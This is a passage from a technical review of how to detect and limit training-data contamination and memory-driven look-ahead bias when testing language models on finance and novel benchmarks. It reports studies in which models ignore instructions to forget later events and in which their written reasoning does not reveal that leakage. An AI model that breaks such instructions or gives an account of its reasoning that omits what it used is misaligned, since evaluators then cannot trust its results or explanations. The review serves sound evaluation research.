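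LAP fell almost to zero for dates in 2024, after the model's December 2023 cutoff. This is strong evidence that it measures something the model learned in training. The researchers also point out that δ was no longer statistically significant in 2024, but that result adds little because LAP varied too little that year for the regression to estimate its effect reliably.

The headline ratings still predicted returns in 2024, with each rating step corresponding to a 0.44-point difference in returns. Memory may have strengthened the earlier results, but the model could extract useful information from headlines without it.

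A positive δ could also arise because dramatic news both moves share prices more and leaves more text for a model to learn from. Average LAP for share prices peaked in 2020, when markets were volatile and news coverage was heavy. The researchers' proof treats an uncontaminated forecast as the best possible estimate of the return, but a rating of good, neutral or bad doesn't record how big the news is. Ratings could therefore go with larger returns on high-LAP days even if the forecasts didn't draw on memorized text. Controlling for the importance of each headline would help to separate the two explanations.

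A low LAP doesn't prove safety either, because it depends on the model accurately reporting what it knows. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 could answer many questions about facts it had reported not knowing. Removing company names may not solve the problem, since a model may still identify the company behind a masked earnings call.

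## How to tell whether a model has seen a source

A tester can search the training data for a document, check how probable the model finds its text, or ask the model about events it could know about only from later writing. Searching requires the most access and gives the clearest answer, but few developers publish their training data. The other methods require less access, but researchers using them have often mistaken differences between old and new text for signs that the model remembered the old text.

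Arunkumar and colleagues tried several of these methods on a collection of every statement and set of minutes that the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, released from February 2000 to January 2026. The 429 documents (221 statements and 208 sets of minutes) are official, free to read and precisely dated, like statistical releases.

### Searching a corpus

OLMo-2 is an open model with published training data. Anyone can use an index of the first stage of its pre-training corpus to count how often an exact sequence of words occurs.

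Short runs of matching words prove little, because unrelated documents share many phrases. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in the Pile, an open corpus with a portion held out of training. On average, the training portion contained 32.5% of the seven-word runs in held-out Wikipedia articles and 62.3% of those in held-out legal texts.

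FOMC statements also repeat whole sentences from one meeting to the next. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore searched only for 14-word runs that no earlier FOMC document contained. They took up to three such runs from an excerpt of each document, and 416 documents had at least one.

The search found 68% of the eligible documents released up to 2021 and none of those released in 2023 or later. The latest match was the statement of 2 November 2022, although the developers give December 2023 as the model's cutoff. So for this source, the effective cutoff of the indexed corpus is about a year before the stated one.

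The type of document mattered as much as the date. Among documents released up to 2022, the search found 183 of 189 statements (97%) but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes (38%). News stories often quote the statements, which may explain part of the gap.

A match proves that a run of words is in the corpus, but not that the whole document is, since the words could come from a quotation. Finding no match proves only that the exact run is not in the index. The corpus may contain the same passage with different punctuation, or the developers may have added the document in a later stage of training that the index doesn't cover. In old books, scanning errors and differences between editions can also break up a 14-word run.

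Other texts restate a filing's figures in different words, so it makes more sense to search for a number than for the sentence that contains it. But a search for "130,497", NVIDIA's revenue in millions of dollars, would still miss an article that gives it as "$130.5 billion".

### Membership inference

A tester without access to the training corpus can try to estimate from a model's token probabilities whether the corpus included a text. This method, called membership inference, works on open-weight models and on the few commercial services that reveal enough of these probabilities.

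Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced a widely used method called Min-K% Prob. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The method therefore ignores the easy tokens and averages the hardest ones:

Min-K%(x) = (1 ÷ E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

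The sum covers only the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues set k to 20.

Suppose a sentence has ten tokens. The model gives eight of them probabilities above 0.5 and gives the other two 0.1 and 0.02. With k at 20%, only the two least likely tokens count, and the score is (ln 0.1 + ln 0.02) ÷ 2 = (−2.30 − 3.91) ÷ 2, or about −3.11. If the model had memorized the sentence, the two lowest probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.4, for a score of about −0.80. A higher score suggests that the sentence was in the training data.

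But predictable text also scores high, so a single score can't show whether a model has seen a text. Researchers instead measure how well a method ranks many texts, using the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. If two seen texts score −0.8 and −2.0 and two unseen ones score −1.5 and −3.1, the seen text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give about 0.5, and a method that usually scores unseen texts higher falls below 0.5.

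Min-K% averaged 0.72 on WikiMIA, a test that Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia pages about events. The seen pages dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 or later. The models could not have trained on pages that recent, but the gap in dates also gave the two groups different vocabulary.

In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) showed how much this matters. They trained a simple classifier to separate seen from unseen texts by counting words, without using the language model. The table compares its AUC with earlier reported results for membership inference on the same kinds of text.

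| Texts | Membership inference | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages (WikiMIA) | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Books in copyright (BookMIA) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Public-domain books from Project Gutenberg | 0.86 | At least 0.97 |

The study that supplied the public-domain books had tried to avoid the problem by using seen and unseen books with similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. The seen books were on Project Gutenberg before the model's release, and the unseen books went online afterwards. The classifier could still tell them apart because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard notices at the beginning and end of its files. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89, partly because the two groups differed in old-fashioned spellings such as "mediæval".

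A random split between seen and unseen texts removes such clues. Duan and colleagues used this kind of split to test five methods on models trained on the Pile. No method had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. Min-K% scored 0.52 across the whole corpus on the largest model (12 billion parameters).

Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, performed poorly in one study. This may be partly because texts inside and outside the training data overlap, and partly because developers train on a vast corpus about once. In a separate experiment, the method worked better on models trained on the same data several times. It may therefore work better on a famous novel, with many copies on the web, than on a small company's 10-K.

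*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports that the AUC of Min-K% ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random subsets of the Pile, so one good result may be luck. Researchers still use WikiMIA to compare methods, as in *Gap-K%* (2026).

A Min-K% score can look like evidence of training when it only reflects the type of document. Arunkumar and colleagues compared scores from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on the FOMC documents with the results of their corpus search, and the AUC was 0.77, which looks like moderate success. But Min-K% separated statements from minutes even better, with an AUC of 0.83, and the search had found nearly all the early statements and far fewer of the minutes. Among documents of the same type and year, the AUC against the search results was 0.54, which could easily be chance.

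Even a method with a high AUC would not prove that a model was trained on a particular text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains that proof requires a known false-positive rate, which is how often a model trained without the text would produce an equally high score. Outsiders usually can't measure this rate because they have no such model to test.

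### Membership scores in financial forecasting

In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to use membership inference to filter out stock forecasts that came from memory. They applied five methods to seven open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, using 42,800 short prompts about 50 large US companies, such as "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at". They counted a prompt as seen by a model if its date was before that model's training cutoff.

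Their combined score had an AUC of 1.000, but one of its inputs was the time between the prompt's date and the cutoff. The cutoff also determined which prompts counted as seen, so the result was circular.

They then removed that ingredient, held the date fixed and checked whether the scores could identify which of the seven models had that date in their training period. The AUC was as high as 0.99. However, the newer models also tended to assign higher probabilities to almost any text than the old GPT-2 models did, so the scores mostly reflected which model produced them. When the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

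TinyLlama seemed to be an exception, with an AUC of 0.93 over the full five and a half years, but gradual changes in the scores over time are a more likely explanation than memory. If memory were responsible, the method should also have worked on dates just before and after the cutoff, but within three months of it the AUC was 0.38.

These results are weaker evidence about whether a model has seen a whole document, because the researchers generated the prompts from templates. The exact sentences may not have been in any model's training corpus, even when the date was well before the cutoff.

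In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Roy and colleagues reported that filtering improved investment returns. They withdrew that claim after finding several errors, including deducting trading costs from the competing strategies but not from their own. In the corrected results, dropping the weakest model worked better than any of the filters.

### Pooling many texts

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference can still work if testers combine weak evidence from many documents. One such method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the scores of a suspect collection with those of a collection the model has not seen, then uses a statistical test to estimate whether chance could explain the difference.

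*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method and two others on 25 models whose training data was at least partly known. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small language model to write an artificial reference collection. CoDeC places another item from the same collection before each text as an example. An example usually makes an unfamiliar text easier to predict, so CoDeC flags a collection as possible training data if the examples often make prediction worse.

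Only 201 of the 335 outcomes were correct, or 60%. The rest included some inconclusive results as well as wrong ones.

The easiest task used subsets of the Pile and models known to have trained on it. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC was right in 16, but only because it flagged every collection as training data, including those held out.

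The post-hoc method failed because 2,000 documents, about the size of a typical test, were too few to train a good text generator. A classifier could easily tell the generated text from the real text without using the suspect model. When Zarzecki and colleagues used reference text from a generator trained on far more data, the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23.

LLM Dataset Inference was unreliable when the two collections it compared differed in ways unrelated to training. It wrongly indicated that OLMo-2 had been trained on parts of two tests, MMLU and DROP, that its developers had not used in training. The reference collections came from other parts of the same tests and may have differed in difficulty or style.

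Zarzecki and colleagues recommend LLM Dataset Inference only when the tester has a reference collection that the model has not seen and that closely matches the suspect one. They would use CoDeC to compare models. They consider open records of training data more reliable than any of the three methods.

A matching reference collection is hard to find for published documents. A model may not have seen a company's 2026 filing, but that filing describes different events and accounting rules from the company's 2020 filing. The author of a new set of questions, however, can create a good reference by never publishing a randomly chosen half. If a later model shows more signs of having seen the published half, those questions were probably in its training data. The comparison doesn't show whether the model has seen the documents the questions are based on.

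### The order of test questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that needs no reference collection. In many test files, the order of the questions is arbitrary. A model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders, but a model trained on it may have memorized which question follows which.

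The tester joins all the questions in their published order and calculates how probable the model finds the whole sequence. The tester then repeats this with the questions shuffled many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled orders tried).

If the tester tries 99 shuffled orders and the published order is more probable than all of them, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. A smaller p-value would take many more shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It divides the file into blocks and compares the probability of each block's published order with the average for its shuffled orders.

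The method was tested on a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose training data included ten test sets, each cut to around 1,000 questions and appearing between 1 and 100 times. It detected every set that appeared at least ten times and sometimes one that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of contamination in four public models.

This test can detect a leaked question file but not a leaked source document. A model trained on the public FinanceBench file, for example, might assign question 8 a higher probability when it follows question 7. A model trained only on the filings might answer every question correctly, but the test would find nothing because the filings don't show the order of the questions.

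The test can't be applied to the sources themselves either, because the paragraphs of a 10-K, the chapters of a novel and the months in a statistical table all have a natural order. A capable model may assign a higher probability to that order even if it has never seen the document. Questions sorted by company or year cause the same problem, which test authors can avoid by shuffling the questions once before publishing them.

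The test can also miss leaked questions. If a developer shuffled the file before training or collected the questions from separate web pages, the model would have had no published order to learn.

### Asking about outcomes from a date alone

A tester can also ask the model for an outcome, giving only its date. This method needs the least access because it requires only the model's text answers, which even commercial models provide. Gao and colleagues used such questions to measure models' recall of share prices.

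Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether the first official estimate of annualized US GDP growth was above or below 2% for each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards "above" by comparing the probabilities it gave the two answers. The AUC here is the probability that a model leans further towards "above" for a randomly chosen quarter with an estimate above 2% than for a randomly chosen quarter with an estimate below 2%.

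A model that knows none of the outcomes can still have an AUC above or below the chance level of 0.5 if it associates some periods with strong growth. Suppose growth exceeded 2% in seven of ten quarters in one period and three of ten in the next. If a model gives every quarter in the first period the same high probability of exceeding 2%, and every quarter in the second the same low probability, its AUC is 0.70, counting ties as half. If the probabilities were swapped between the periods, its AUC would be 0.30.

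The right baseline is therefore a model that answers the same questions but whose training text ended before the outcome. The researchers used ChronoGPT, a family of models with a separate version trained on text up to the end of each year. In the row marked "date-matched", they tested each quarter with a version whose training text ended before the outcome was known.

| Model or rule | AUC on the GDP questions |
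|---|---|
| Rule based on earlier growth | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, date-matched | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, training text up to 2011 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.66 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.79 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.83 |

The training data for one ChronoGPT version ended in 2011, so it could have included some of the earlier outcomes but none from 2012 to 2024. That version still scored 0.60 on questions about those later years. The version whose training data ended in 2019 scored 0.70 on later outcomes, although there were only 21 of them and the uncertainty was large. The smallest Qwen model's score of 0.66 looks like evidence of memory when compared with 0.5, but not when compared with 0.64.

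Six of the seven modern models did clearly better than the date-matched ChronoGPT, even after correcting for the seven comparisons. This is good evidence that they remembered something about past growth. They mostly remembered which years were strong. Within a single year, their AUCs were only 0.53 to 0.62, and there were too few questions to tell whether they knew individual quarters. These models are small, and GPT-4o's much more accurate recall of GDP suggests that larger ones remember more.

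The researchers drew no conclusion from a second set of questions, which gave the date of an interest rate change and asked whether the FOMC had raised or lowered rates. The largest Qwen model had an AUC of 0.95, but date-matched versions of another model family, DatedGPT, still scored 0.79 on the 31 changes they could be tested on, and the researchers could not explain why.

The study also tested whether memory improved forecasts. Each model read the FOMC documents and rated features such as the risk of inflation, and a statistical model combined these ratings with economic data to estimate current GDP growth. Compared with using ratings from the date-matched ChronoGPT, using ratings from models that could have memorized later events had effects ranging from a 0.9% increase in the typical forecast error to a 3.4% reduction. With only 50 quarters of data, the smallest reduction the study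 could reliably detect was between 8.8% and 13.1%. The result is therefore compatible with either no benefit from memory or a modest one.

### What a negative result permits one to say

A test may find nothing because the model has not seen the material, or because the test is too weak to detect that it has. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a way to estimate how much exposure a test could miss. It depends on the number of independent items, m, and on how far apart seen and unseen items score:

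e = (average score of seen items − average score of unseen items) ÷ standard deviation of unseen items.

For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting exposure, the smallest detectable share of exposed items is approximately

2.486 ÷ (e × √m).

For a test with 150 questions and an e of 0.5, the smallest detectable share is 2.486 ÷ (0.5 × 12.25), or about 41%, so the tester could easily miss a model that had trained on a third of the questions. If e is 0.2, the formula gives slightly more than 100%, so the test would be underpowered even if the model had trained on every question. An e of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56 if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. That AUC is close to what Duan and colleagues found for the better membership methods on a random split. With 10,000 questions and the same e, the smallest detectable share would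 be about 12%.

The formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose how many items to test, it failed in all nine of their direct trials, partly because it is unreliable for small samples. Simulating the actual test in advance gave safer estimates. Measuring e requires examples the model is known to have seen and others it is known not to have seen, and a classifier that reads only the text must be unable to tell the two groups apart.

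After a negative result, a tester can therefore say, for example, "this test had an 80% chance of detecting exposure if at least 41% of the questions had leaked, and it found no evidence of exposure". That is much weaker than saying the questions are clean. If a corpus search finds no match, the tester can say that the particular runs of words searched for are absent from the indexed data. With date-only questions, the tester can say that the model did no better than memory-free readers on the same items, and should also report how large a difference the test could have detected.

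Shihab and colleagues count independent source items, so 500 passages from one 10-K count as one item. Splitting a document into many passages therefore doesn't make the sample larger. A negative result for a single novel, statistical release or filing is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

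## Screening questions, masking names and altering documents

Testers sometimes have to use a source that may be in a model's training data. They can drop the questions the model answers from memory, mask names and dates, alter the document, or tell the model to ignore information from after the document's date. All four methods can reduce the effect of memory, but none reliably removes it.

### Closed-book screening

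In closed-book screening, a tester asks a model each question without supplying the document and drops the questions it gets right. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a test on 103 full-length novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. Some are in copyright, and the rest are in the public domain, mostly from Project Gutenberg.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 11,584 short-answer questions using both plot summaries from Wikipedia or Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and matching passages from the novels. A version of GPT-4o then searched the web to check each answer, and the researchers kept only the questions whose answers it confirmed. They also dropped questions whose keywords returned very few Google results, because real readers would be unlikely to ask them.

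Finally, they put the questions to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without the novels, and dropped any question that at least one of the four answered correctly. This step removed most of the original questions, and only 1,124 (just under 10%) remained after all the steps. One reason may be that a model that has learned a Wikipedia summary can answer questions based on it.

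Du and colleagues then gave 12 models a closed-book test on the surviving questions. OpenAI's o1, which had not been used to filter the questions, scored highest at 11.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% when given the whole novel in the prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.4% of the surviving questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 7.3%, even though all four filter models had already failed every one of them. Different settings may explain part of this, but a model's answers can also vary from one attempt to the next. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer, and testers would catch more remembered questions by asking each one several times.

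### What screening does to a test

Screening removes questions about well-known events and keeps those about details that few people write about. The remaining questions may therefore be harder than the ones readers usually ask.

Screening also concentrates errors in the answer key. A model that remembers the right answer won't match a wrong key, so questions with wrong keys are nearly always kept. Suppose 1% of 10,000 questions have a wrong key, and the filter models correctly answer 90% of the others. Screening then leaves 100 questions with wrong keys and 990 with correct ones, so the error rate rises from 1% to about 9%. When Du and colleagues checked 100 SagaScale questions by hand, 95 were fully correct.

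Testers have to repeat the screening for every new model, because a newer model may recall details that none of the four filter models could. It may even have trained on SagaScale, because the researchers published the questions and answers. Each round makes the test smaller, and dropping the questions that o1 answered would leave about 990. Scores from before and after a round aren't directly comparable, because they come from different sets of questions.

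A question that a model always fails without the text may still not be safe, because supplying the text may help the model recall more of what it learned in training. Karpinska and colleagues made this argument about novels.

### Correcting a score for memory

A tester can also keep the remembered questions and adjust the score. Let a be the model's accuracy with the document, and c the share of questions it answers from memory. Let r be its accuracy on the other questions, which it can answer only by reading. If the model gets all the remembered questions right, then

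a = c + (1 − c) × r,

which rearranges to

r = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c).

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly with the document and 30% without it. Then r = (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.71. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SagaScale, the correction lowers the score only slightly, from 79.6% to about 77%.

The formula assumes that having the document never causes the model to get a remembered question wrong, and that the closed-book test reveals everything the model remembers. If the document prompted the model to recall the answers to another 20% of the questions, the true value of c would be 0.50 and r would be 0.60. The formula also counts lucky guesses in the closed-book test as memory, which matters most for multiple-choice questions.

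Treating 0.71 as the model's reading accuracy on the whole test also assumes that the remembered questions are as hard to answer by reading as the others. In the example, the model answered 50% of all the questions by reading. If it had not remembered the answers to another 30%, it might have found all of them in the document, or none, so its true reading accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

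### Masking names and dates

Masking removes details that could help a model recognize a document. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested it on chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls between January 2006 and September 2023, all before GPT-4o's cutoff. In their method, entity neutering, a language model replaces names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders such as "number_a". They then asked GPT-4o to identify the company, quarter and year.

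One masked statement mentioned production bottlenecks, design centers and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture company Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right for some of the companies and size groups in the study.

| Companies | Company correct | Year correct | Quarter and year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
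| Apple | 100% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| Meta | 100% | 73.5% | 2.0% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| Amazon | 85.3% | 30.7% | 4.0% |
| Large companies | 65.8% | 44.7% | 8.1% |
| Medium companies | 40.8% | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Small companies | 30.9% | 33.3% | 5.8% |

The last column may understate how well GPT-4o dated the calls. It gave the right year for 73.5% of Meta's calls, so even if it had picked quarters at random, it should have got both the year and quarter right about 18% of the time, not 2%. One possible explanation is that the researchers' data listed each call under the quarter in which it took place, while GPT-4o named the quarter whose results the call covered. Most companies hold the call in the following quarter, so the two labels would differ. They match for Apple because its financial year begins around October, so it reports its first-quarter results in the first calendar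 quarter.

Masking worked better on short texts. When GPT-4o received at least ten masked headlines about one company from a single month before its training cutoff, it named the company in 21% of cases, and in 70% of cases for seven big technology companies. When it received one headline at a time, it named the company for 7.5% of headlines about the largest tenth of companies, compared with 7.0% for always guessing the company with the most headlines.

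GPT-4o also named the company for 29% of the 133 groups of headlines from after its cutoff. It can therefore identify a company, perhaps from its line of business, without having been trained on the news in question. Identifying a company lets the model use anything it has memorized about what happened to that company, but doesn't show that it has memorized anything.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for valid masking. The masked task must be future-invariant, and the model must do better than chance on it, because a poor result might only mean that the masking removed too much information. The task is not future-invariant if the model can name the company and date, and it may not be even if the model can't, because the model might still recognize the industry or the state of the economy.

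Lopez-Lira and colleagues also describe studies that favor masking. Engelberg and colleagues, who proposed entity neutering, found that masked texts received similar sentiment ratings to the originals and predicted share returns about as well. This suggests that the ratings came mainly from the wording, but the model could also have recognized the companies despite the masking. Another study found that anonymized headlines gave better forecasts than the originals, even for dates within the training period. The suggested reason is that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its assessment of the news, and that this hurt the forecasts more than memory of later events helped them.

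Financial accounts may be easier to mask than speech. In *EDINET-Bench*, models could rarely identify a company from its figures. However, Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which changing the numbers in financial statements reduced models' predictions to chance accuracy. That study's researchers suspected that the models had been relying on memory, but the changes may also have destroyed information the models needed.

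Masking of this kind can't help with extraction tests. If a placeholder replaces the revenue figure, a tester can no longer ask for the revenue.

### Translating and editing novels

A tester can also change details instead of hiding them. For *XL²Bench*, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024) made three altered versions of a set of Chinese and English novels. In the first, they translated the Chinese novels into English and the English novels into Chinese. In the second, they replaced key details such as names, places and times throughout the text and the questions. In the third, they inserted a short story as an extra chapter and added questions about it.

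The effects were measured on one model, InternLM2-Chat-20B. All scores in the table are out of 100. The chapter-counting score is accuracy, and the others measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | Original | Translated | Details replaced | Story inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Describing characters' relationships | 28.9 | 13.9 | 17.7 | 15.6 |
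| Summarizing the novel | 17.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| Counting chapters | 53.3 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Speaking as a character | 11.7 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 13.8 |

Ni and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the changes reduced the effect of contamination, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Machine translation introduces errors, and an unrelated chapter can make a summary less accurate. A tester could separate the two effects by making the same changes to a novel the model can't have seen. If the score fell by two points on the new novel and five on the old one, memory would probably account for about three of the five points.

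Each change also leaves the model able to use some of what it memorized. Translation keeps the plot the same, and a famous novel may be in the training data in both languages. Inserting a story lets the tester ask new questions, but the model can answer questions about the original novel from memory as easily as before. Replacing names may not hide a novel either, since GPT-4 Turbo recognized several novels after Karpinska and colleagues had changed the main names.

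### Changing the right answer

A tester can make a remembered answer useless by rewriting the text so that a different answer is correct. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this to four existing question-answering tests.

They first used DeepSeek-R1 to look for signs of memory. They flagged a question if the model answered it without the passages or got it wrong after a rewording. They also flagged it if the model kept its original answer after they changed the question to contradict its original meaning. They then revised between 61% and 81% of the questions in each test as a result. The standard is loose because a model can fail a reworded question for reasons unrelated to memory.

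For each flagged question, a language model found the passages containing the evidence and wrote several versions that contradicted the original facts. In one illustration, "Dubai" becomes "Mars". The researchers then kept the version with the highest value of

PPL(question) − PPL(question given the new passage).

Perplexity (PPL) measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Fang and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the new passage strongly contradicts the model's memory. More directly, a high value means that the passage makes the question easier to predict.

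Scores fell most on HotpotQA, a test whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Fang and colleagues also tested most of their models on it without any passages, which allows a rough check of the correction formula. The fourth column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to their scores, which are the share of answers that exactly matched the key.

| Model | Original passages (a) | No passages (c) | Corrected score (r) | Rewritten passages |
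|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 41% | 47% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 39% | 54% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 37% | 49% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60% | 37% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 26% | 51% | 41% |

For all nine models with both results, the score on rewritten passages was about 2 to 12 points below the corrected score. The models may have remembered more than the test without passages showed, or the rewriting may have made the questions harder. On 2WikiMQA, a similar test, five of the nine models scored higher on rewritten passages than the corrected score. The correction is therefore too rough for judging small differences between models.

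There is some evidence that the rewriting made the questions harder. Fang and colleagues also replaced each answer with a random alternative and rewrote the evidence to match. GPT-4o then scored 49% on HotpotQA, compared with 45% on the deliberately contradictory passages, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 50% compared with 42%. They conclude that the contradictory passages are better at preventing models from answering from memory. But both kinds of rewriting make the remembered answer wrong, so part of the extra drop may have occurred because the contradictory passages were less plausible or harder to follow.

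A model tested on rewritten passages also has to ignore what it memorized from the originals, which it wouldn't have to do with a new document. Its score may therefore understate how well it would read new documents.

Rewritten passages can also leak into training data once a tester publishes them. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the original and rewritten versions of 2WikiMQA and found that the models remained less accurate on the rewritten version. This suggests that models learn the rewritten text more slowly, though they may still be able to memorize it.

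### Altering accounts and official figures

Accounts and statistics are harder to alter convincingly than stories because their numbers depend on one another. Suppose a tester changed NVIDIA's revenue for fiscal 2025 from $130,497 million to $110,497 million. The reported growth of 114% would have to become about 81%. Profits, margins, taxes, cash flow, sales by product and management's explanation of the year would also have to change. If the tester missed one of these, the document could support two different answers to the same question.

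Multiplying every dollar amount in a report by the same factor, such as 1.07, would keep the totals consistent but leave growth rates and profit margins unchanged, so a model could still answer questions about them from memory. It is safer to change a detail, such as the number of offices a company leases, if nothing else in the report depends on it.

The figures in official statistics also depend on one another. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force. To raise it from 4% to 5% with the same labor force, a tester would have to add 25% more unemployed people and spread them across the age groups and regions in the release. The new rate would also have to fit the previous months' figures and the agency's comments. Even a consistent release could describe an unlikely economy, with high unemployment in a year when every other indicator was strong.

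Altered figures can still be useful for testing extraction, where the model only has to copy what the document states. A model may notice that a figure looks wrong and "correct" it, but Kochelka and colleagues found that models mostly followed altered facts about obscure subjects. Altered figures don't work for testing forecasts, because an invented economy or company has no real outcome to compare with the forecast. Testers should label altered documents, since an unmarked copy on the web could enter training data as fact.

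### Fake dates

Telling a model to ignore later events avoids changing the document, but GPT-4o could still recall GDP growth after 2010 when its system message gave that year as its cutoff. *Fake Date Tests* presents a more general check that doesn't require knowing how good a forecast made without knowledge of later events would have been.

The researchers gave models the current US interest rate, GDP growth and inflation, and asked them to forecast one of the three a year ahead. They told the models to use no knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the forecast date, except the supplied figures. Some prompts gave the real date, such as 15 May 2005, while others presented the same figures as current on 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should produce the same range of forecasts for both dates.

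The experiment covered 80 dates from May 2005 to February 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of each prompt. All three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test on all three indicators, even after a strict correction for 80 comparisons. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the 2020 pandemic.

In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. When the prompt gave the real date, the models usually interpreted these figures as the start of a recession. When it gave the 2030 date, the models put more emphasis on rising inflation and gave higher forecasts for all three indicators.

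This shows that the models broke the instruction, but not that they used the outcome. For the 2008 forecasts, Kimi-K2 often mentioned events between the 2005 cutoff and November 2008, which a real forecaster in 2008 would have known about. The researchers read a sample of responses and found few references to anything after the forecast date.

A second test used the real forecast date as the cutoff. The models failed again, but the difference could come from legitimate background knowledge as well as from knowledge of the outcome. At least one response clearly used later events. Qwen3, forecasting inflation as of August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

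A model could also react to a date for reasons unrelated to memory. To check this, the researchers compared forecasts across different fake dates up to 2035. These forecasts usually differed much less from each other than forecasts with real dates differed from those with fake dates, although some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month.

### Simulated ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance. The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, 201 of them settled before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

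The models did better on the older questions. Li and colleagues measured the gap as the average Brier score on the newer questions minus the average on the older ones, where lower scores are better. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% for questions about business but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive more coverage.

The newer questions don't seem to have been much harder in themselves. In the first two weeks after each question opened, human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models scored 0.11 and 0.24. Those model scores probably come from prompts without the instruction, because the gap of 0.13 is about twice the gap Li and colleagues report with the instruction.

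Even after the human comparison, part of the remaining 52% could come from the newer questions' longer forecasting horizon. A model that really used only knowledge from before 2023 would have to forecast about two years ahead or more for those questions, but less than a year and a half for the older ones.

Other results suggest that memory still matters. GPT-5.1's scores worsened abruptly for questions settled after September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's did so after January 2025. Each change came at the model's own cutoff, whereas a longer horizon should make forecasts worse gradually. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored a worse 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions settled after both cutoffs.

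Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference once the instruction was in place. Models trained specifically for reasoning had larger gaps than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't mention events after the cutoff. A tester therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's explanation, though the leak is sometimes visible. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments.

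Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose suppressing unwanted knowledge without relying on instructions. They fine-tune one small model on material to forget and another on material to keep. Each time the large model chooses a token, they adjust its score for every candidate:

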